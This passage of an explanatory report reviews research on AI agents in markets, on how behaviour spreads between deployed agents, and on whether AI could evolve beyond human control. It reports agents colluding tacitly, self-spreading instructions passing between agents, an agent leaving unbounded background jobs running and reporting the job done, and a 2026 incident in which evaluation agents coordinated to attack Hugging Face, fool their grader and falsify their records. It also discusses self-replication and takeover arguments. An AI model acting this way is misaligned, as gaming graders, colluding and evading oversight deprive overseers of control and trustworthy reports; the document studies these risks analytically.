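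The best remedy also depended on the risk rule. When all the agents responded to volatility, giving them different settings reduced the fall by 65%, while slowing their trading reduced it by only 19%. Every agent still sees the same rise in volatility when trading is slower, but agents with different settings respond to it at different points. When all the agents responded to losses, slowing their trading reduced the fall by 34%, and giving them different settings had no clear effect. Those agents were already reaching their limits at different times because their clients held different amounts of stock.

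These results depend on how strongly trades move prices. Kohli assumed that four times as much selling moves a price only twice as far, which makes a cascade weaken as it grows. Researchers have found this pattern in real markets. When price impact was instead proportional to the amount sold and every agent had risk rules, the fall grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%. The combined remedy's effect depended less on the assumptions than the size of the falls did. It reduced the falls by 59% to 70% under all fourteen alternative assumptions that Kohli tried, including proportional impact.

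The model leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' selling. These traders could steady the market by buying at the bottom, or destabilize it further by selling first.

### Speculators that learn to create bubbles

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, but agents that learn could discover how to profit from other traders' reactions. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two sets of simulations, from joint work with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which agents did this.

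In the first set, Q-learning agents received private information about an asset and learned how aggressively to trade on it. They colluded without any agreement, as Tian's sellers with a shared prompt did. They often traded less than competing speculators would, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. When the market had little noise, they held back because they had learned that aggressive trading would lead the others to trade aggressively too. When it had a lot of noise, they held back only because a few bad results had taught them to avoid aggressive trading.

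In the second set, from Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the agents could also plan by estimating how a trade would change the conditions they faced later. The market included positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct a wrong price. After good news, the planning agents bought together and pushed the price above what the news justified. The positive-feedback investors then bought too, and the planning agents sold at a profit as the price fell.

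Human traders would find this hard to coordinate. Once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If one spoils the plan early, there is no large bubble to exploit, so the others would find it hard to punish that speculator. When feedback trading was strong, the agents still learned to coordinate without communicating.

Kohli cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that language models' forecasts extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people's forecasts do. Household agents that rely on such forecasts might act as the feedback investors, buying into a bubble that planning agents had started. Nobody appears to have simulated both kinds of agent together.

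A market can have this kind of feedback even if only one trader learns. Banerjee and Szydlowski's *Trading against Algorithms* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a Q-learning trader's demand depends on the returns it has received, and its trades affect later returns. In the model, this loop makes volatility rise and fall over time and returns partly predictable.

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms transfer to real markets better than experiments on people, because an algorithm cannot distinguish a laboratory from a market. That removes only one of the usual doubts, since the simulation simplifies the feedback investors and arbitrageurs, and real ones might stop following prices after losing money a few times.

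### A run on a fund

Investors can also cause a collapse by expecting one. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with fifty investors. Thirty of them decided whether to redeem, which means withdrawing their money early, and the other twenty always stayed. Redeeming paid 1. To pay it, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal hurt the investors who remained. If W investors redeemed, each of the others received

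2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ (theta) describes how well the fund's investments are doing. At a θ of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, and redeeming becomes the better choice once more than twenty others do it. The same is true, with different tipping points, for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range an investor should always redeem, and above it an investor should always stay.

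Thirty Q-learning agents, trained together over 500,000 rounds, all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then made θ the probability that the investments would succeed, and agents who stayed got nothing if the investments failed. This left average payoffs unchanged, but the agents now redeemed when θ was below about 0.85, a threshold well into the range where staying was better whatever the others did.

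The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. When θ is 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Each failure of the fund lowers an agent's estimate of that value by a tenth, so five failures in a row reduce it to 0.94, and the agent switches to redeeming. It then learns about staying only from its occasional experiments, which become rarer as training continues. Its withdrawals also lower the payoff for everyone else. Once the other 29 agents redeem, staying is worth only 1.05 on average, and a single failure can be enough to make the last agent redeem too.

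Making failures less severe helped a good deal. When investors who stayed received 0.75 even after a failure, with the average payoff held constant, the agents' switching point fell by about 0.2. Slower learning only delayed the problem.

Anand and colleagues simulated the language-model investors by querying DeepSeek R1 separately for each of the thirty decisions, with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. Adding the risk of failure barely changed these investors' decisions, because they calculated the average payoff and didn't learn from bad luck. When one choice was better regardless of what the other investors did, they all took it.

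Between those two ranges, the agents split. Some stayed because they expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they expected caution, assumed even odds or prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were apparently enough to change its reasoning.

A split is still risky. When θ is 0.55 and fourteen others leave, an investor does worse by staying than by redeeming. The split also depended on the prompt's wording, with fewer investors redeeming when it described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund.

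### Whether language models herd

These results seem to conflict with Kohli's assumption that language models respond alike. Kohli cites a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' measures of news sentiment, and a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which language-model traders behaved similarly. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, thirty copies of one model couldn't agree.

The studies tested different kinds of judgement. There is usually a defensible answer to whether news is good for a company, and models trained on similar text are likely to find the same answer or make the same mistake. But when two outcomes are equally stable, there is no such answer to what other investors will do. Anand and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they gave each investor a slightly inaccurate private reading of θ, all thirty reasoned the same way, redeeming if the reading was below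 a threshold and staying if it was above. At a θ of 0.55, sixteen redeemed and fourteen stayed, but only because their readings differed. If θ had been much lower, every reading would have been below the threshold and all thirty would have redeemed.

A test of thirty agents under calm conditions could therefore make them look more independent than they are. But neither study shows how current models would behave in a live market. Anand and colleagues tested one model from 2025, which made each decision once and had no memory of earlier runs. Kohli's agents were formulas whose correlations came from research on language models. If Kohli is right about risk rules, models that disagree about every stock could still sell at the same time because their owners gave them the same instructions for limiting losses.

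The instability observed in real markets came from simpler programs: the booksellers' pricing rules, the fund's selling program and the traders around it, and the portfolio insurance of 1987. None of these involved a language model. The runs and bubbles among Q-learning agents, and the split among language-model investors, have occurred only in simulations.

That may be partly because nobody could recognise a real case. Goldstein points out that no available data show which traders rely on which algorithms. The agents' influence might not show up in ordinary statistics either. In one of Kohli's ten-year simulations, agents that managed 15% of the market raised the index's annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, because nearly all their effect came in a few bad weeks.

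## How behaviour spreads between deployed agents and into later models

Investors' agents that share a model or a risk rule can all sell at once without communicating. Deployed agents also pass behaviour to one another directly, through messages, shared files and public posts. Habits can spread this way much faster than through selection, which requires people or programs to replace agents.

When many agents do the same thing, the behaviour may have spread from one to another. People may also have kept the agents that did it and dropped the rest, or the agents may have done it from the start because they share a model, an operator or a task. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the agents did before they came into contact and who decided which of them to keep.

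### When one agent passes a habit to more than one other

Suppose a coding agent wrongly blames the server for a failing test and writes in its notes that other agents can ignore the failure. It hands the notes to four agents before someone clears its memory. Each has a 30% chance of believing the claim and copying it into its own notes, so the error spreads to 1.2 new agents on average. If those agents share their notes in the same way, the tenth round of handovers produces about 6 new carriers, the twentieth about 38 and the fortieth about 1,470.

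Mathematicians call this a branching process. Its growth depends on

R = c × p

where c is the number of agents that each carrier reaches and p is the chance that each of them adopts the habit. The expected number of new carriers grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If agents checked claims more carefully and p fell to 20%, R would be 0.8, and the error would reach only five agents on average, including the first. But if each agent then started sending its notes to eight others, R would rise to 1.6. Testing a single agent can measure p, but c depends on how people connect the agents.

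An error that begins with one agent can die out by chance, as a lone corner-cutter's line can. Even when R is 1.2, this happens about six times in ten. In a limited population, growth also slows as the error spreads, because more of each carrier's contacts already have it. If agents can pick up the error again after someone clears their memory, then at the same R it levels off when about a sixth of them carry it.

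In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured p for instructions that tell an agent to pass them on. They used a language model to write such instructions and improve them over several generations, then tested the best ones on chains of agents. In each chain, an agent carrying the instructions talked briefly with a new agent. The program then wiped the new agent's memory of the conversation, leaving only what that agent had saved in its files, and introduced it to the next agent.

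Of the carriers, 88% had saved the instruction in a file that the model reads at the start of every session. These carriers passed it on in 55% of meetings, so the instruction would spread if each of them met at least two agents. Carriers that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17% of meetings and would each have to meet about six agents. They usually failed because they never mentioned the instruction.

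These rates are high partly because the researchers had bred the instructions to spread, mostly on two fairly susceptible models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass them on, though GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do often got distracted and forgot to pass the instructions on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped the spread almost completely. The researchers then bred more than 150 new versions against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had this warning, and none got past the first new agent.

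### What survives retelling

An idea can keep spreading while its content changes. In some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, agents passed on their instruction as often as before, but the message lost most of the original ideology after several hops. For example, a call to defend the rights of AI systems became a general promise to treat other minds as real. The agents had retold the message in their own words and mixed it with their standing instructions to be helpful.

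Ordinary facts also get lost. In a small experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles in different styles and, after each rewrite, answered factual questions about the original using only the latest version. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% after eight rewrites. If every rewrite did equal damage, each one lost about 6% of what was left, which would be easy to miss when comparing any version with the one before. Newer models may well do better, and an agent that can look up the original need not lose any facts.

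Exact copying protects a message from this decay, and the bred instructions often ended up requiring it, but copies still changed occasionally. Papadopoulos and colleagues sent four instructions through chains of twenty hops, in which only versions that had spread could continue. Two instructions gradually changed, while most surviving copies of the other two were identical to the original. In a later direct test, some of the altered versions spread better than their originals. This is selection among messages, and it can happen without anyone copying or removing an agent. Each version had only fifty trials, enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

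### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. People prompted most of what the agents did.

Early on, a person was prompting two agents every few messages, but the researchers thought the agents had got stuck replying to each other, and one owner shut an agent down. The researchers then tried to create a real loop by telling two agents to respond to each other's posts. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents drew up a protocol for working together, and one of them set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

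In branching terms, this loop had an R of exactly 1, because each message led to one reply. It could continue forever without growing. If three agents had followed the same rule in one channel, each message would have drawn two replies, and the tenth round of replies would have contained 1,024 messages.

Most other attempts to cause a loop failed or ended by themselves, but one left two background programs running with no stopping point. A researcher had asked an agent to keep a timestamp in a file and check whether it was out of date. The agent started the two programs and reported that the job was done.

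The clearest example of spread in the study involved caution. A researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. The agent that had refused warned the other that the request looked like manipulation, and the other replied that it would stop accepting such requests. Both ran on the same model but had acted differently before they talked, so a shared origin can't explain the change. However, the second agent only said it would stop, which is weaker evidence than a later refusal would be.

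A planted instruction also travelled between agents. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules kept in a document that he or she could secretly edit. The agent sent a link to the document to a second agent without any person telling it to. This shows that such rules can pass from one agent to another, but not that the second agent would pass them to a third.

Two agents that agree may be making the same mistake. Two Claude agents received an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, and both rejected it. They checked by asking their owner through the account that the email said a thief controlled, then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. They were right about the email, but a real thief would have passed the same check. They probably reached similar judgements because they shared a model, and talking to each other only made them more confident.

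### A forum for agents

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion, invented a private language and declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site's 1.5 million claimed agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

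Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at when each account posted. The software that most of the agents used activates an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt one at any time. Li measured how irregular the gaps between posts were for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. About 15% had regular timing, which suggests that the agents ran by themselves, and 55% had very irregular timing, which suggests human prompting. The rest were unclear.

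Of the six most talked-about phenomena, four started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one followed a suggestion built into the platform, and one had mixed signs. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Just four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments.

The timing of an agent's posts is an imperfect guide to whether a person is directing it. An owner can tell an agent what to write about and leave it to post on schedule, and a busy or faulty computer can make an autonomous agent irregular. Li's tests of promotional language and similar features found no link with timing. Evidence from a 44-hour shutdown offers some support for using timing, since 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing. But owners had to reconnect autonomous agents too, so the result may partly reflect which owners were paying attention.

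Whether agents passed a theme on is also a separate question from who started it. Li found that themes faded quickly in conversations between agents, losing half their strength in less than one level of replies. In threads apparently started by people, about 30% of a theme's strength would survive from one level to the next, compared with 38% in autonomous threads.

In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) looked for phrases spreading through the posts of 90,704 Moltbook agents. They identified 10,323 cascades, each a set of posts by at least two agents that shared a phrase of two to five words. A few cascades were enormous and most were small. This pattern is often seen when content goes viral, but phrase frequencies in ordinary writing look similar, even among authors who have never read each other. Agents might also share a phrase because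 they run on the same model or have the same owner.

The results for exposure are hard to reconcile. In one statistical model, agents were more likely to adopt a phrase after seeing it more often, though the effect levelled off. In another, each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. The agents that had seen a phrase many times without using it may have been the ones least inclined to use it.

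Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for posts that asked agents to pass a message on, and found about 2,000 by some 400 authors. In the most prominent campaign, seven accounts with nearly identical schedules wrote most of the posts. Some other agents followed the request, but posting soon stopped after those seven did. If R had been above 1, it would have continued. The agents' crab-themed religion lasted slightly longer without its main promoter, though people who had read about it in the news may have helped sustain it.

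There is some evidence of milder influence. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month, found that agents adopted the norms of the communities they posted in and objected when others broke them. Later replies in a thread were also more hostile when early posts were hostile, though a divisive topic could produce both. Agents usually left an argument before it escalated. Moltbook provides good evidence that people drove many agents from one source and that agents briefly influenced each other, but little evidence that any idea sustained itself.

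### The July 2026 incident

Agents influenced one another far more strongly in the July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which agents had tried to fool their grader. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

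The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, some noticed signs of other agents and found a way to exchange messages. More than fifty joined in within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

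The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing correct answers mattered less, and many agents already believed that their tasks had none. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected the group's research to help them all and because they tended to help their peers.

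A shared origin explains part of this, because many of the agents had the same kind of broken task and had begun looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. Contact changed how they went about it. After agents reported a promising line of attack on 11 July, hundreds dropped other projects to work on it. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined quickly.

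The simple branching model fits poorly here because a single post on a shared board can reach every agent at once. Some agents also directed others. During its active periods, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all work assignments, and nine of thirty randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. A shared technique for falsifying parts of an agent's own records spread less widely. METR found clear signs that about 7% of the agents it studied had used it, although METR probably missed some.

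Selection cannot explain why participation in the attack rose during those days, because nobody was keeping or copying the agents that joined. It may have played a role earlier, during training. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. If training rewarded attempts that benefited from the message boards, it could have strengthened the habit of looking for other agents. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. Its staff also relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, so the smaller percentages are approximate.

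### How a group settles on a convention

Agents can also influence one another without trying to. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each pick one of ten letters as a name. The two agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

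Groups of 24 agents soon agreed on one name, after an average of about fifteen rounds per agent or fewer with three of the four models. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Different runs ended with different names, so the agents reached agreement through contact with each other and didn't simply start with the same answer.

The shared model still influenced which name won. Some names won more often than others even when agents showed no preference in their first choice, so testing agents with no history would not have revealed the bias. Ashery and colleagues traced it to how the agents used their memories. After two failed attempts to match, agents with one particular history chose the favoured name 85% of the time, while agents with the mirror-image history chose the other name only 45% of the time.

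Such biases affect the outcome more in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that small groups of GPT agents choosing between two words settled on the same one about 63% of the time. This rose to 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. Chance early choices can decide the outcome in a small group but average out in a large one.

As with the message formats, a single dissenter changes little once a group has agreed. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a name other than the established one. Below a certain number of these agents, the group stayed divided, but above it the whole group adopted the new name. More agents were needed when the model tended to favour the established name. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the share of dissenters needed becomes easier to predict in larger populations, where it approaches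 the value given by equations that ignore chance.

A convention therefore spreads differently from the error in the coding agents' notes, which could start with a single carrier. If an agent adopts a convention only after enough of its contacts have, the spread depends on the agent's threshold, meaning how many contacts must adopt first. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) found that agents running on five language models had lower thresholds than people in two kinds of choice. In their simulations, replacing even a modest share of the people in a network with such agents made new behaviours spread more widely.

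### From one model's output to the next model's training

Agents' posts, code and reports can end up in the text that developers use to train later models. Developers also deliberately train models on other models' output, because it is cheap and easy to produce. Behaviour can therefore pass from an agent to a later model even if the two have never exchanged a message.

Traits can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed on in a similar way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister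 associations.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights. When two models start from the same weights, a small adjustment that makes one imitate the other's numbers also tends to make them more alike in other ways. This kind of inheritance is therefore mainly a risk within a family of models, and reading the data may not reveal it. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues that found a similar effect in conversation, where specially chosen words shifted other agents' preferences for animals without retraining.

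Inheritance leads to selection only when some outputs are more likely than others to reach the next model. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers flatter the reader, and people publish flattering answers 1.5 times as often as the rest. If each new model learns only from the published answers and reproduces their rate of flattery, flattery makes up about 14% of the next model's answers and more than half by the sixth generation. If half of each model's training text instead comes from people, who flatter a tenth of the time, the share settles at about 16%, still above the original tenth.

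Repeated training on generated data can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on text the previous one had written. Rare content disappeared first, and later the text became repetitive or nonsensical. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

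Models trained on other models' output degrade partly through chance and partly through error. If a fact appears in one text in a thousand and a model learns from a thousand generated texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. That model cannot learn the fact, and neither can any model trained only on its output. The fact can disappear even if nothing selects against it, just as Hintze's self-copying models lost facts that made no difference to their survival. Each model also reproduces its training text imperfectly and passes its mistakes on.

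Keeping human data prevents most of this damage. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, models degraded much less when a tenth of the original data was kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), models became steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier training data. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the models did not collapse, even though human data became a smaller and smaller share of the total. In a simple mathematical case, a model's error grew in proportion to the number of generations when data was replaced, but never exceeded about 1.64 times its original level when data accumulated.

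This is a good reply to the claim that generated text must eventually ruin later models, since developers have little reason to throw away their old data. It is a weaker reply to the concern about inherited traits, because a model can pick up another model's preferences and still be highly capable. Developers can be fairly sure that people wrote the text collected before about 2020, but that text doesn't cover later events. For those, developers have to use text from an internet where agents also write.

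## The dispute over whether AI will evolve beyond human control

Samuel Butler, an English novelist, applied Darwin's theory to machines in 1863. He predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, but thought they would probably treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. Researchers now debate both ideas in more exact terms. Most accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they disagree about what this means for people.

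### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks reaches a pessimistic conclusion in four steps:

1. Competition leads companies and armed forces to give AI more autonomy and fewer restrictions, so people direct its development less.
2. Selection then largely determines which AI systems exist.
3. Selection favours selfish systems.
4. The mechanisms that can make cooperation pay will not work between AI and people.

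Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, such as its code or habits, often at the expense of others. The system need not intend this. He counts as selfish an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person unemployed, and also one that helps other AI systems but not people.

The evidence that competition weakens human direction comes mainly from the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Deep learning produced stronger and more versatile systems, but developers understand them much less well. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are selfish. Hendrycks expects the pressure to be greatest in war. Leaders who believed they would certainly lose unless they gave AI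 more autonomy might accept a 10% chance of losing control of it.

Selection could then favour selfishness in several ways. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has every option the first one has, plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes do better, and other firms may copy it. Agents that are hard for a business to switch off will also tend to last longer. As such agents spread, people have less control over what comes next, and selection determines more of it.

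How much an agent gains by breaking the law depends on how often it gets caught and how much its owner loses as a result, but being hard to remove is an advantage in almost any market.

Hendrycks argues that the usual reasons for cooperation mostly favour cooperation among AI systems rather than with people. Reciprocity and reputation work only while people have something to offer in return, and people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Group selection would favour groups made up only of AI systems once human members added nothing.

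Kin selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely they are related. This is Hamilton's rule. Hendrycks argues that people are more closely related to cows than to AI, so kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other.

More intelligent systems might also be more moral. This would protect people only if AI could discover moral truths by reasoning, those truths were good for people, and AI acted on them. Hendrycks thinks each of these could be true but would not bet humanity's future on all three.

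### Selection by breeders

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich published a detailed reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, in 2025. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. The conditions are a minimum, and populations that meet them can differ greatly in how they evolve.

To describe these differences, they borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is how faithfully offspring resemble their parents. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is whether small changes in design usually make only small differences to fitness, which allows selection to improve a design gradually. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating.

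Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from the textbook case, mainly for the reasons in this table.

| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| **New variants** | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers planned |
| **Inheritance** | From one parent or a few | From many sources, including rival firms |
| **What decides which variants continue** | Survival and reproduction, without foresight | Choices by people with some foresight |

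The last row matters most to their argument. Wild animals are often selfish because nobody chooses which of them breed. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and they often kill dogs that attack people or keep those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" for any population whose reproduction people control, and they consider AI domesticated so far. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for selection without a breeder.

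Hendrycks had partly anticipated this objection in an appendix, arguing that people under competitive pressure often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so calling their choices artificial selection changes little. This is a fair reply when buyers can't see the harm or it falls on others. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, people wrote the payment rule and controlled all the copying, and accuracy still collapsed. But those agents became useless rather than selfish, and a customer would probably have noticed.

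Boudry and Friederich respond to the point about competition with examples from other technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. These examples show that competition can reward safety, but a plane crash is hard to hide, whereas a false claim by an AI sales agent may never be discovered.

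Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it can fail in many more ways, and that even its developers don't fully understand it. Breeders had a similar problem before anyone knew about genes, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich conclude that breeding in ignorance can be dangerous without favouring selfishness. Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe either, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

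An AI system might also work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would pretend only if it were already selfish, so pretence cannot explain where selfishness comes from. That is true of deliberate pretence, but in Harris's proof deception can spread without prior selfishness, because programs that happen to fool evaluators leave more copies. Boudry and Friederich's second point is a better answer. They argue that deception would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

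Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could become as dangerous as Hendrycks fears if they began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. They call this "going feral", as when farm animals escape and breed in the wild. Even then, they suspect that very intelligent systems would plan their own successors rather than rely on natural selection. This would make the process less Darwinian but not necessarily better for people.

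### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. It discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which an open environment determines what survives.

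In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers the main arguments of Müller and colleagues. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving in this direction, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that people still choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, which would make the system a breeder scenario.

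Müller and colleagues also criticise the comparison with farm animals. Breeding a cow for more milk does not make it harder to control, but people select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control other species. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can run commands and use the internet.

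A third disagreement concerns models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that when many users copy and change a model, the process is closer to ecology than to farming. A company might select for obedience, and a platform that uses its model might then select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders, however many there are. Thousands of medieval farmers developed crops without a central plan, and because their preferences differed, they produced many varieties. The comparison is reassuring only if users want different things. Developers on Hugging Face worked separately but still changed their copies of models in similar directions, at least in how they labelled and documented them.

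Evolution can be both less Darwinian and more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich treat the ability of AI lineages to borrow from each other as a reason to consider AI less Darwinian. But bacteria often acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from other lineages, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes, and an AI system could likewise find and add code it needs to survive. Planned changes can also be faster than random ones. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Steels calling the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

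Boudry agreed in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought the paper exaggerated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July in *Reply to Boudry*.

Their most persuasive point is that breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, so they may never see a fault that seldom appears. This applies even if people keep full control of copying. Suppose an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. It has about a 90% chance of completing a 10,000-task test without a failure. If its copies then do a million tasks a day, people should expect ten disasters a day. Darwin noticed the underlying problem when he wrote, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, that people can select only on external, visible traits.

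Müller and colleagues also argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, which it might use to gain new capabilities, including the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks it is too early to call language models deceptive, because a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will just continue the story. That explanation is harder to apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face later that July, since they were working on technical tasks. Their behaviour is evidence that agents can deceive, but it is not evidence that deception spread because deceptive agents left more copies.

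Müller and colleagues report that AI systems in tests have already copied themselves without human help. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

Boudry expects feral AI to appear eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove it would favour the systems best at avoiding removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but predicts a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. Some computer viruses do change their own code, but most don't mutate at all, as Boudry and Friederich themselves observed, so their record is weak evidence about software that evolves.

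The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that people must plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible because society's survival may be at stake. Their version leaves out the condition that the measures be cost-effective. It also concerns how to act under uncertainty, so it cannot show that Boudry's estimate of the danger is too low.

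### Helpfulness as insurance

Lo and Zhao's model of human and AI populations tests Butler's more hopeful idea, that dependence on people would make machines kind. In the model, a helpful copy of an AI system devotes a fraction c of its resources to serving people, so in normal times it leaves fewer successors than a self-directed copy, which uses all its resources to replicate. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in shared weights, hits every copy in a lineage at once. People then restore each helpful copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s.

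Suppose that shocks occur in 2% of generations, helping costs 10% of resources, and AI cannot recover by itself. People restore every helpful copy and no others. Over 100 generations with two shocks, three lineages have very different results:

- If none of its copies help, the first shock destroys the lineage.
- If all its copies help, people restore all of them after both shocks, but the lineage leaves 10% fewer successors in each of the other 98 generations.
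- If a fifth of its copies help, the lineage leaves only 2% fewer successors in a normal generation, though people restore only a fifth of it after each shock.

The lineage in which a fifth of the copies help ends up about 170 times as large as the one in which all of them do. Helping works like insurance, and selection favours the lineage in which the right share of copies help.

In the long run, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

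p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

where p is the chance of a shock and a is the AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. If the result is negative, selection favours no help at all. If it is above 1, selection favours help from every copy. With the same values of p and c, the formula gives these shares.

| People's accuracy (s) | AI cannot restore itself | Capacity is 5% of people's | Capacity is 10% of people's |
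|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 20% | 15% | 10% |
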